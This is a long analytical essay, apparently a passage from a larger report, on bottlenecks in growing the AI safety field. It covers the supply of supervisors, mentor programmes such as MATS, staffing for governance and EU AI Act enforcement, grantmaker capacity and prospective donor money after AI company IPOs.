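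Another possible explanation is that employers fail to recognise good candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance, yet interviewees described posts that stayed open for months. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

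Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. If this is common, the field is overlooking people who could supervise. But one organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the career changers came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants.

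Leaving a post empty can be sensible. Suppose a good hire is worth 100 a year, while a bad one achieves nothing and wastes supervision worth 60 in total. Over two years, a candidate with a 50% chance of working out is worth 70 on average. Waiting six months for someone with a 90% chance is worth 129. But if that person takes 15 months to appear, waiting is worth only about 62, and the employer should have hired the first candidate. Employers have even less reason to wait that long if they expect dangerous AI soon.

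### A model of how supervisors multiply

A simple model shows how fast a field can produce its own supervisors. Each senior person supervises *m* juniors for *T* years. A share *q* of those juniors become senior, and a share *a* of the seniors leave each year. Then

yearly growth of the senior group = m × q ÷ T − a

Suppose there are 100 senior researchers, each supervising two juniors. Training takes four years, 40% of juniors who finish become senior, and 5% of seniors leave each year. Of the 200 juniors, 50 finish in the first year and 20 of them become senior. Five seniors leave, so the number of seniors grows by 15%, from 100 to 115. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI safety.

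| Change | Growth per year | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | |
| Three juniors per senior (m = 3) | 25% | Research managers who take over planning and progress checks |
| Three years of training (T = 3) | 22% | Practice on large codebases, placements in policy offices |
| Half of juniors become senior (q = 0.5) | 20% | Better selection, practice in choosing research questions |
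| 10% of seniors leave each year (a = 0.1) | 10% | Better offers elsewhere, insecure funding |

A senior with three juniors has less time for each, which can lower *q*. If *q* fell from 40% to 25%, growth would be about 14%, slightly lower than with two juniors. A third junior speeds up growth only if *q* stays above 27%.

Recruiting experienced people from other fields avoids the wait for juniors to mature. In a group of 100 seniors growing 15% a year, adding five recruits a year who can already supervise would raise growth to 20%. Career services such as Successif and High Impact Professionals try to bring in such people.

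The formula somewhat overestimates growth, because in a growing field most juniors started recently. If every junior needs exactly four years, growth settles at about 12%.

The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. A larger pool may help employers choose better juniors and so raise *q*, but it doesn't create places. In the example, 100 seniors can take on 80 new juniors in a year, 50 to replace those who finish and 30 because the senior group has grown. At that rate, giving places to 2,000 fellows a year would require 2,500 seniors, about as many people as work in the whole field. Many fellows don't want or need a place, but the gap between the number of fellows and the number of places is large.

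In this model, someone who can supervise adds the most. At 15% growth, one additional senior today leads to about four after ten years, if there is money to employ everyone.

### Does the field lack people willing to mentor?

Kidd reported in November 2025 that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be a mentor by 2.2, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 1.25. If these rates held for three years, fellow applications would rise almost sixfold and mentor applications almost elevenfold, but the number of researchers would only double. Kidd concluded that the field was short of training programmes and founders, and acknowledged a conflict of interest from running such a programme.

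The last rate is consistent with the 16% to 26% a year that McAleese's counts suggest for technical safety, but some employers seem to be growing faster. Kidd said on the podcast that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. These figures are compatible if such teams are a small part of the field or hire many of their staff from other safety organisations. In the second case, their growth adds less to the field than it seems to.

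The mentor figures seem to contradict the claim that supervisors are scarce. Mentor applications were growing faster than fellow applications, which would be unlikely if too few people were willing to mentor. MATS clearly isn't short of volunteers, since it accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program had 63 fellows and 20 mentors that winter, or about three fellows per mentor. In summer 2026, it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, though the ratio may exaggerate the change because some mentors work in groups.

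Employers could still lack supervisors. A MATS mentor guides a fellow for about three months, while MATS recruits the fellow, pays the stipend and provides a research manager. A supervisor at an employer may be responsible for an employee for years. Presumably, many researchers would welcome an assistant for a summer if someone else paid, but lack the time or skill to train a permanent colleague.

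MATS also chooses mentors partly for their research, not only for their ability to supervise. A committee of experts rates the research, and according to Kidd it has tended to rate governance researchers lower. One critic complained that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the hardest problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that two mentors were involved, that both did important research, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a researcher to train.

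The 27% figure therefore rules out a general shortage of willing mentors, but there could still be a shortage of people employers trust to develop juniors. MATS could learn more by assigning fellows to a random selection of the mentors it narrowly rejects. If those fellows did as well as the others, funding for places would be limiting the programme more than the supply of mentors.

### Roles that few qualified people apply for

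Kairos and Constellation report that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract zero to five, even when hundreds of people apply.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers first among the people who are hard to find. They help researchers make project plans and keep to them. The job requires management experience, social skills and some knowledge of the research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research. Kidd said organisations with 10 to 30 staff want such people more than any other type.

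Senior operations staff are scarce too. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers by handling the contracts, recruitment and payroll. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organisations can find finance and legal staff outside the field, but usually want programme managers who already know it. Candidates for senior posts tend to have either experience or commitment to the field's aims, but not both. This account relies partly on unpublished data and on five interviews with senior operations staff.

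Fieldbuilders need to know the field's people and priorities well, and Zurek sees almost nowhere outside the AI safety community to recruit them. A reader found that astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of organisers. Those organisers would still have to learn about AI safety, but some of the shortage probably comes from searching too narrowly.

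Technical work also has gaps. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, for which few training programmes exist.

These reports are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours based its list mainly on a conversation with Kidd, and Zurek warns that most published evidence, except on grantmaking, comes from Kidd and MATS. Kairos and Constellation run a programme to train the kinds of staff they describe as scarce. But they have also tried to hire such staff themselves, as has IAPS, so the shortage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

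### Did the field build its entry route for researchers?

Christopher Clay, who also collected the data on where fellows go, argued in 2025 that the usual route into the field causes these shortages. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people outside research. People who don't excel at research tend to leave before they find out that the field needs other skills. Those who stay may later run organisations or do advocacy, even though they are best at research. Clay suggested that someone at the 94th percentile of research ability, who just misses a research fellowship, might be at the 99th percentile for government or advocacy work.

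Clay also thought that employers mistake research training for commitment. In Clay's example, two people apply for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has an MBA and years of management experience in technology, and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expected many employers to see the first as more committed, even if the second had worked hard to show commitment.

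An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the first applicant for a different reason. They could train a researcher to be an adequate manager, but couldn't teach a manager enough technical understanding to decide which projects mattered. They added that candidates could easily show enough commitment. A former civil servant who had taught mathematics to non-technical staff agreed about the training, because all the students had dropped out. Clay wrote that the hiring manager's reply had changed their mind.

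The objection is strong for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but doesn't apply to running events or payroll. Even for research managers, employers don't all want the same thing. In *Senior Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for somebody to lead a team of research managers, MATS asks for three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. The hiring manager also supported part of Clay's case. They had hired four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's applicants, and thought a reviewer who hadn't understood their backgrounds might have rejected two or three of them.

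The imbalance in training also looks smaller next to the number of jobs. Research fellowships train seven or eight people for every one trained by the other programmes, but Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few thousand people do research and a few hundred do other work, so training places are split in roughly the same proportion as jobs. A bigger problem may be that short programmes for beginners can't produce experienced managers. MATS has nevertheless begun to widen its intake, and its *Autumn 2026* announces a first track for founders and fieldbuilders.

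### New organisations as a source of places

An ordinary recruit fills an existing post, while a founder can create several. If nobody else would have started the organisation, the founder can take some credit for all the work it makes possible. Kidd argued that the field undervalues founders because researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers.

New posts at an organisation relieve the shortage of supervisors only if it also finds new supervisors. Suppose two senior staff who each supervise two juniors leave their jobs and start an organisation with four junior posts. The field gains no supervised places. If they also bring in an experienced manager from another industry who can supervise three more people, the field gains three such places.

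A critic of Kidd's argument pointed out that people who only want the field to grow can join existing employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can hire many people. A new organisation is easier to justify if it does work that nobody else is doing than if it is the fifth company testing AI models. Another commenter warned against encouraging beginners to found organisations, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor. The commenter struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder.

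Zurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce. Zurek guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and perhaps only a few achieve much, but nobody seems to have counted. Incubators haven't reported a lack of promising applicants. They often expect founders to have the credibility of a research career, so potential founders may exist but fail to get support.

Some people become founders because nobody hires them. Of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five had started building something independently and three were exploring the idea. One interviewee worried that the field would end up with many disconnected projects while promising existing ones needed help to grow.

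### How AI tools change the demand for juniors

AI systems now do much of the routine work that junior researchers and engineers used to learn from. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers use these systems far more effectively than juniors do. They notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build software that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years.

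Surveys of other industries show a similar but modest expectation. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. About 31% of those whose firms hire at entry level expected AI to reduce that hiring over the next two years, and 25% expected it to reduce the hiring of experienced staff. Most expected no change. In an experiment, managers were randomly given a description of additional work as either standardised or complex. Those who read about complex work were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior.

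Much safety research is complex in this sense, so junior researchers' jobs may be more secure than routine junior jobs. However, the survey measured intentions, and some of the expected cuts may be due more to weak business than to AI. Among firms with falling revenue, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling.

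Evidence on actual hiring is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a US study that found employment fell substantially among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. But other research found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after allowing for remote work. A study of 110 economies found that vacancies did not fall significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

The content of jobs is also changing. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed 9.4 million US job adverts from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the adverts contained fewer tasks that AI could speed up. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and 39% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so a junior job in AI safety may survive but require more judgement from the start.

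Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer supervisors later. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that employers use entry-level jobs to assess people, train them and build a pool for promotion. If AI led each senior in the model to take on one junior instead of two, the senior group would grow by 5% a year instead of 15%. South Korea's software industry may face this problem. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that IT job adverts there fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024 and that only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs. It cautions that the fall in junior hiring is hard to attribute to AI.

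AI also changes how juniors learn once they have a job. Some engineers at Anthropic report that colleagues now take questions to its AI model Claude first, leaving fewer opportunities for mentoring. This might free seniors to supervise more people, but juniors who talk to them less may acquire their judgement more slowly.

Others expect AI to make newcomers useful sooner. Kidd said on the podcast that AI tools reduce the technical skill a person needs to contribute, and that young people have an advantage because they have practised with the newest ones. A fifth of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of becoming involved.

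If AI let juniors train in two years, half the time assumed in the model, the senior group would grow by 35% a year. But if faster training also halved the share of juniors who became senior, growth would fall back to 15%. The outcome depends on whether AI helps juniors learn to judge research or only to produce more of it.

Forecasts of what employers will want next also differ. Kidd expects the greatest demand to be for people who can manage others and coordinate projects. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. For now, those organisations mostly want researchers who can run experiments quickly on existing lines of work, so a newcomer who prepares only for future demand may struggle to get a first job.

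## Policy and governance work

A technical nonprofit with a new grant can hire anyone who can do the research, as long as somebody has time to supervise them. A ministry or congressional committee has much less freedom to hire. Politicians decide how many people it may employ, an election can reverse their decision, and the law often reserves posts for citizens. A government office can therefore lack staff who understand AI even when thousands of people want to work on AI policy.

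The US government went from cutting staff to seeking AI experts within about a year. The Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes mass layoffs of federal workers in 2025. By July 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government, was urgently recruiting experienced people for AI security work in the executive branch. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reports that Horizon blamed a shortage of government staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity for holding back effective action.

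Horizon's main fellowship pays the salaries of the people it places, so it can add experts to an office that has no budget for them. The office still has to supervise them, and they can stay only if the office later finds them a permanent post.

### Three labour markets

People use "AI governance" for three kinds of work with different employers and different limits on hiring.

| Market | Typical employers | What mainly limits the number of posts | Common barriers |
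|---|---|---|---|
| Research and advocacy on severe AI risks | Think tanks, campaign groups | Grants, managers' time | Location, a record of relevant work |
| Government | Ministries, legislatures, regulators, AI institutes | Budgets, laws, elections | Citizenship, security clearance, credentials, location |
| Corporate compliance | Banks, insurers, technology companies | Companies' legal duties and business risks | Knowledge of an industry and its rules |

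Corporate compliance is by far the largest of these markets. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), a study hosted by Georgetown's CSET, covers 4.46 million US adverts for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. About 388,000 mentioned ethics skills and 367,000 mentioned governance skills, including 115,000 that mentioned both. More than 100,000 adverts a year therefore mentioned at least one of the two, whereas McAleese counted about 500 people in non-technical AI safety work worldwide.

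The share of AI adverts mentioning such skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. The total number of AI adverts nearly doubled by 2022, then fell back almost to its 2018 level, so roughly two thirds more adverts mentioned these skills in 2023 than in 2018.

Few of these jobs are likely to involve work on severe AI risks. The governance search terms included "compliance", "risk management" and "stakeholder engagement", so a bank's advert for a data scientist who knows risk management could count. Finance and insurance had the highest share of such adverts. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that some hires would spend only part of their time on ethics or governance. Not every advert leads to a hire, and the data end before the main AI laws took effect.

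A shortage in one market is therefore weak evidence of a shortage in the others. A bank that can't find a compliance manager may raise the salary or retrain one of its auditors, but neither step helps a Senate committee that needs somebody with a security clearance. The committee's vacancy, in turn, doesn't show that think tanks need more researchers. Similarly, a count of 100,000 job adverts a year doesn't imply that GovAI, which ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, has many openings.

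People move between research and government. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), former fellows went to the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Senate, among other places. Compliance overlaps with policy and governance work mainly at the companies that develop the most advanced AI, where complying with a safety law can mean deciding how to test a dangerous model.

### Skills and barriers to entry

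*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five earlier posts to list the skills that governance employers look for. These skills include understanding how a political system works, getting along with people across the political spectrum, explaining technical matters in short memos, and judging when a proposal has a chance. Some jobs also require deep knowledge of a subject such as AI chips or the Chinese AI industry. No single job requires all of these, but unpublished data that Zurek saw suggest high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

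Newcomers can learn how export controls work by reading, but it is hard to learn from reading which official can quietly block a proposal. Employers therefore often expect some experience inside government, which is hard to get without a government job.

Several programmes try to help people enter policy work. Horizon doesn't require policy experience. It trains fellows part time for about three months and then helps them find a placement of up to two years, according to the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks. GovAI lends some of its researchers to the British technology ministry and to the OECD.

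Citizenship, visas and location can also exclude people, regardless of skill. Horizon's urgent programme accepts only US citizens, prefers people who have held a security clearance, and offers nearly all its posts in Washington. Permanent residents may apply for the main fellowship but can be ineligible for placements that need a clearance, according to Opportunity Desk, a website that lists such programmes. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* is open to remote fellows in many countries, but the think tank can't sponsor US or UK work visas. One reader of Zurek's post complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the US, the UK and the EU, and that the few open to everyone are for technical people.

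These barriers can leave few eligible candidates among many applicants. Suppose 400 people apply for a post in Washington. If half of them are citizens, a quarter of the citizens have relevant experience, and a fifth of those have a clearance, only ten are eligible. If another thousand non-citizens applied, the post would look far more competitive, but there would still be only ten eligible candidates.

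### Competition for policy fellowships

Applications to GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The number of fellows grew faster, from 36 to 81, so the ratio of applications to places fell from about 270 to about 220. (The director's note in the same report gives 74 fellows for 2025, which would make the ratio about 240.) GovAI's full-time staff grew more slowly than its fellowships, by about a third in 2025.

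The 2025 applicant total averages 6,000 for each of that year's three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,300 applicants reported for GovAI's winter 2026 fellowship. The difference may come from how unfinished applications were counted, or the tracks may have recruited separately.

IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, depending on the quality of the applicants. If a round of that size drew 2,000 applications, the low end of the "thousands" that 80,000 Hours reports for one round, about 2% of applicants would get in. Few qualified people applied to help run the fellowship, probably because that job requires someone who can already manage a programme and knows the field, while the fellowship accepts people with no policy experience.

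GovAI also reports growing demand for operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers. In 2026 it opened a fellowship track for people with experience in such work. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* mentions that the AI Security Institute and other organisations proposed projects for the first round. IAPS has added a similar track.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has 35 fellows for 2026, its largest group so far, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Most fellows receive several placement offers, and nearly all find a host. Government offices and think tanks evidently have useful work for them, but Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, so this demand is weaker evidence that hosts would create posts at their own expense.

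Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, while about 60% of GovAI's have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The two figures aren't comparable, because Horizon counts policy jobs on any subject, while GovAI leaves out people who are still studying or who work in other parts of AI safety. At IAPS, more than half of the most recent fellows extended their stay by four to twelve weeks, which could mean their projects were going well or they hadn't yet found a job.

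Zurek counted 15 to 20 policy fellowships, at least a few of which left places empty, and guessed that several hundred people complete one each year. If 500 people finish each year and 60% of them end up working in AI governance, the field gains 300 people a year. That is twice what McAleese's estimate of 30% growth implies for non-technical work. GovAI's fellows probably do better than most, and some find jobs that McAleese didn't count.

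There is much less evidence on jobs than on fellowships. Zurek found "close to zero" public information about the hiring needs of governance organisations, and the most comprehensive post on the subject dates from 2023. Fellowship acceptance rates can't show whether think tanks or government AI institutes have enough good candidates for their posts.

### The demand created by AI laws

A new law can create jobs at a regulator, at the companies it covers and at organisations that advise both. The EU AI Act is the clearest case so far. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It must also handle complaints from the public, companies that build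 on the models, and whistleblowers.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit is only part of the Office, so this figure isn't comparable with McAleese's earlier count of 50 people for the whole Office. Three weeks later the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested. Each request creates work for the company's compliance staff and then for the officials who read the answers.

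*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the European Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts had already asked it to increase enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). That would require growth of about 45% a year for four years but create only 124 posts, probably fewer than the number of people who complete a policy fellowship in a single year. The EU regulator could be badly understaffed and still have room for only a small fraction of the people who want such work.

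National authorities may eventually need more people than Brussels does, but they have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. People who trained for this work expecting jobs in 2026 may have to wait.

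In the United States, new state laws give much of the work to AI companies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws cover only the largest developers, so the work may require a few hundred specialists rather than thousands of inspectors. It is unclear how many people the states themselves will employ.

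The laws also change what policy researchers do. GovAI expects much of its 2026 research on risk management to be about how companies can comply with the rules in California, New York and the EU, including how auditors should examine those companies. One of its researchers helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. Once a law has passed, someone who can write a workable audit procedure may be more useful than someone whose main skill is arguing for the law.

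It is harder to say how demand has changed at the British and American AI institutes. McAleese's figure of 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute was a guess from 2025, and there is little information on the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Horizon's urgent recruitment suggests that the executive branch as a whole wants more AI expertise, but it doesn't show how many permanent posts the branch will fund.

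### Competing for officials' attention

Policy advice achieves little unless an official has time to consider it, and many groups want to reach the same few officials. Suppose a hundred groups each want an hour a month with someone in a unit of 36 people who each work 150 hours a month. The meetings take up less than 2% of the unit's time if the groups are willing to meet any member, but two thirds of the head's month if every group insists on seeing the head of the unit.

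Research on lobbying suggests that such crowding is very uneven. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) examined a random sample of 137 issues from US lobbying reports and found that the busiest 5% attracted more than 45% of the lobbying, while the quietest half attracted less than 3%. If AI policy is similar, one more group working on a well-known bill joins many others, while a group that studies how the Department of Labor should measure AI's effect on jobs, as GovAI did in 2025, may be one of only a few. But the study measured how many groups were active, not how much each achieved, and some issues attract little lobbying because they matter little.

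A newcomer can also save officials time. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already share their aims, by supplying information and labour those legislators lack. If they are right, a think tank adds to what an office can do when it answers a technical question or drafts an amendment, but competes for the office's time when it only wants a meeting. A fellow working inside the office adds even more, because they can read the think tanks' memos and decide which deserve attention.

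GovAI received a growing number of requests for expert input from governments and AI companies in 2025. Officials evidently want more advice from organisations they know, but this does little to help a new, unknown group. Groups can reduce the burden on officials by acting together, as the eight think tanks did when they sent the Commission one letter.

The best argument for more groups is that they can reach different officials. 80,000 Hours mentions a concern that the field has linked AI safety with liberal politics, making political cooperation harder. If that concern is right, another group with the same politics might do harm, while a conservative one might persuade people who ignore the other groups. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recruits for its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* from the conservative policy world, including congressional staff. GovAI's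 *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* emphasises work with both parties. These programmes show that their organisers see a gap, but they do not yet show that filling it changes policy.

The same argument applies to places. A researcher who speaks Polish and knows the ministries in Warsaw doesn't compete with the groups in Brussels. Officials in Illinois have new questions because of a new law there. Finland and Norway are leading an effort with 20 other countries to set up an international body to monitor AI safety. If it succeeds, governments that have few AI specialists will need people to represent them.

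More groups can also mean more conflicting advice, and it is hard to tell afterwards whose advice helped. A governance grantmaker told Zurek that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that advocates often strongly disagree about which of their own actions did any good. Even a failed bill can have benefits. 80,000 Hours thinks SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject.

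## Funding and opportunities for researchers already in the field

Researchers already in the field may have to share money, time and attention with a newcomer, but they may also gain a colleague whose results they can use.

### When newcomers leave less money for others

Suppose a foundation gives a fixed $10 million a year, which pays 100 researchers $100,000 each. If 25 equally good newcomers apply, either everyone gets $80,000 or 25 people get nothing. If the newcomers instead have better projects than the people they displace, the field still gains, because the same money pays for better work.

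Staff time can limit the number of grants instead. Staff have to read each proposal, judge the applicant and argue for the grant, so a foundation can have more money than its staff have time to award. In the next table, a foundation has money for 200 grants, would approve a third of the proposals its staff examine, and rejects any they don't have time to examine.

| Proposals received | Proposals staff can examine | Grants made | Success rate | Money left over |
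|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 100 | 33% | half |
| 600 | 300 | 100 | 17% | half |
| 600 | 600 | 200 | 33% | none |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% | none |

Applicants have the same 17% chance of getting a grant whether 600 proposals overwhelm a small staff or 1,200 proposals exhaust the budget. More money would help only if the budget is the limit, and more staff only if staffing is. When staffing is the limit, newcomers can make it harder for others to get a grant even while half the money is unspent.

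### A billion dollars and a few dozen grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's main shortage seems to be staff. Its grants for technical safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its staff expected to make $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, though Coefficient had warned in the March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Coefficient wanted to help start new organisations, which at first takes far more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones.

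In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient, estimated that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise the number to between 70 and 90. If 60 grantmakers distributed a billion dollars a year, each would be responsible for about $17 million. With only 30, each would be responsible for about $33 million.

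While at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient also closed an open call for AI governance proposals to give its staff more time to plan new projects and look for founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

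Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, objected in a comment on that appeal that spending the money shouldn't be so hard. He named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use: MATS; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the risks of AI models. The Fund takes on temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it does more harm than good, the Fund should stop.

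Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the appeal, gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient.
- It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It may have found uses for more money only after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

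Only the last two reasons describe a shortage of staff. The second implies that the money isn't surplus, because Coefficient Giving would rather keep it for something better. If so, a newcomer with a strong project competes with existing organisations for money that Coefficient would otherwise spend later. Coefficient acknowledges that some of its budget choices still fund one area at the expense of another.

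Muehlhauser also expected new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications. The value of another grantmaker therefore depends on how often these searches for founders succeed. Coefficient's letter cites MATS as an early grant that succeeded. MATS began as a student side project, with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and five fellows in its first round. But funders choose their best examples, and Hazell says many successes are too sensitive to publish. One commenter reasonably wanted more evidence before accepting that the field needs more people doing this work.

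Another commenter extrapolated McAleese's head count to 1,400 workers in 2026, divided by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if they were funded. Nobody knows that number, so the ratio can't settle the dispute. The ratio does suggest that existing grantees shouldn't take up all the grantmakers' time.

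Funders' hiring standards may explain part of the shortage. More than 1,500 people applied for the grantmaking jobs, according to a rejection email that one commenter posted. Readers suggested hiring people slightly below the usual standard, using outside reviewers, or letting promising candidates start with small grants. Muehlhauser replied that managers' time is scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that funders' teams have still grown quickly, with Longview Philanthropy going from four grantmakers to ten in a year and Coefficient's technical safety team tripling.

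*What's wrong with grantmaking*, a critique from 2026, proposes that specialists work out what the field lacks and design projects to provide it. Applicants currently do both and also have to show that they can carry out the project, so a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. Under the proposal, grantmakers would only have to decide whether a particular person could carry out a plan. This should save time on projects that someone can specify in advance. It would suit exploratory research less well, because the applicant may be the only person who sees why the question matters.

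### Small grants and individual applicants

A shortage of grantmaking staff is hardest on people seeking small grants. One commenter on the Coefficient appeal pointed out that a grant's legal and administrative costs depend little on its size. Suppose a grantmaker spends 20 hours on a $100,000 grant to an independent researcher and 100 hours on a $5 million grant to an organisation. The grantmaker gives out $5,000 per hour of work on the researcher's grant and $50,000 per hour on the organisation's. If the grantmaker's time is the only limit, the researcher's project has to do ten times as much good per dollar to justify each hour equally well.

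It is unclear whether an individual researcher's chances of getting funded are improving or worsening. Coefficient made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of applications. The money awarded more than tripled, so if the total amount requested grew by less than that, Coefficient funded a larger share of it. Even then, independent researchers could have done worse while organisations did better.

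Governments are another source of money. One commenter's list of AI safety funders included the UK's AI Security Institute and ARIA, a UK research agency. But public money can be slow to obtain. Another commenter mentioned government programmes in other fields that fund fewer than 5% of applications, and space technology grants that require 75-page proposals. An established laboratory can pay someone to write such a proposal, but a newcomer has to take time away from research to do it.

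### New donors and the risk of one large funder

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. A year later, new donors were about to become very rich from the stock market debuts of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Bradley Olson (2026) expects to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

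Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many of its 5,300 employees may also become donors, though most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027.

AI safety will get only part of this money. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. Its supporters favour global health as well as AI safety, and animal charities also hope for donations. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year. That is more than half of what Coefficient expected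 to give in 2026, and grantmakers would have to find projects to fund with it. Hazell also expects new grantmakers to attract money, because donors give more readily when someone they trust can find and check projects.

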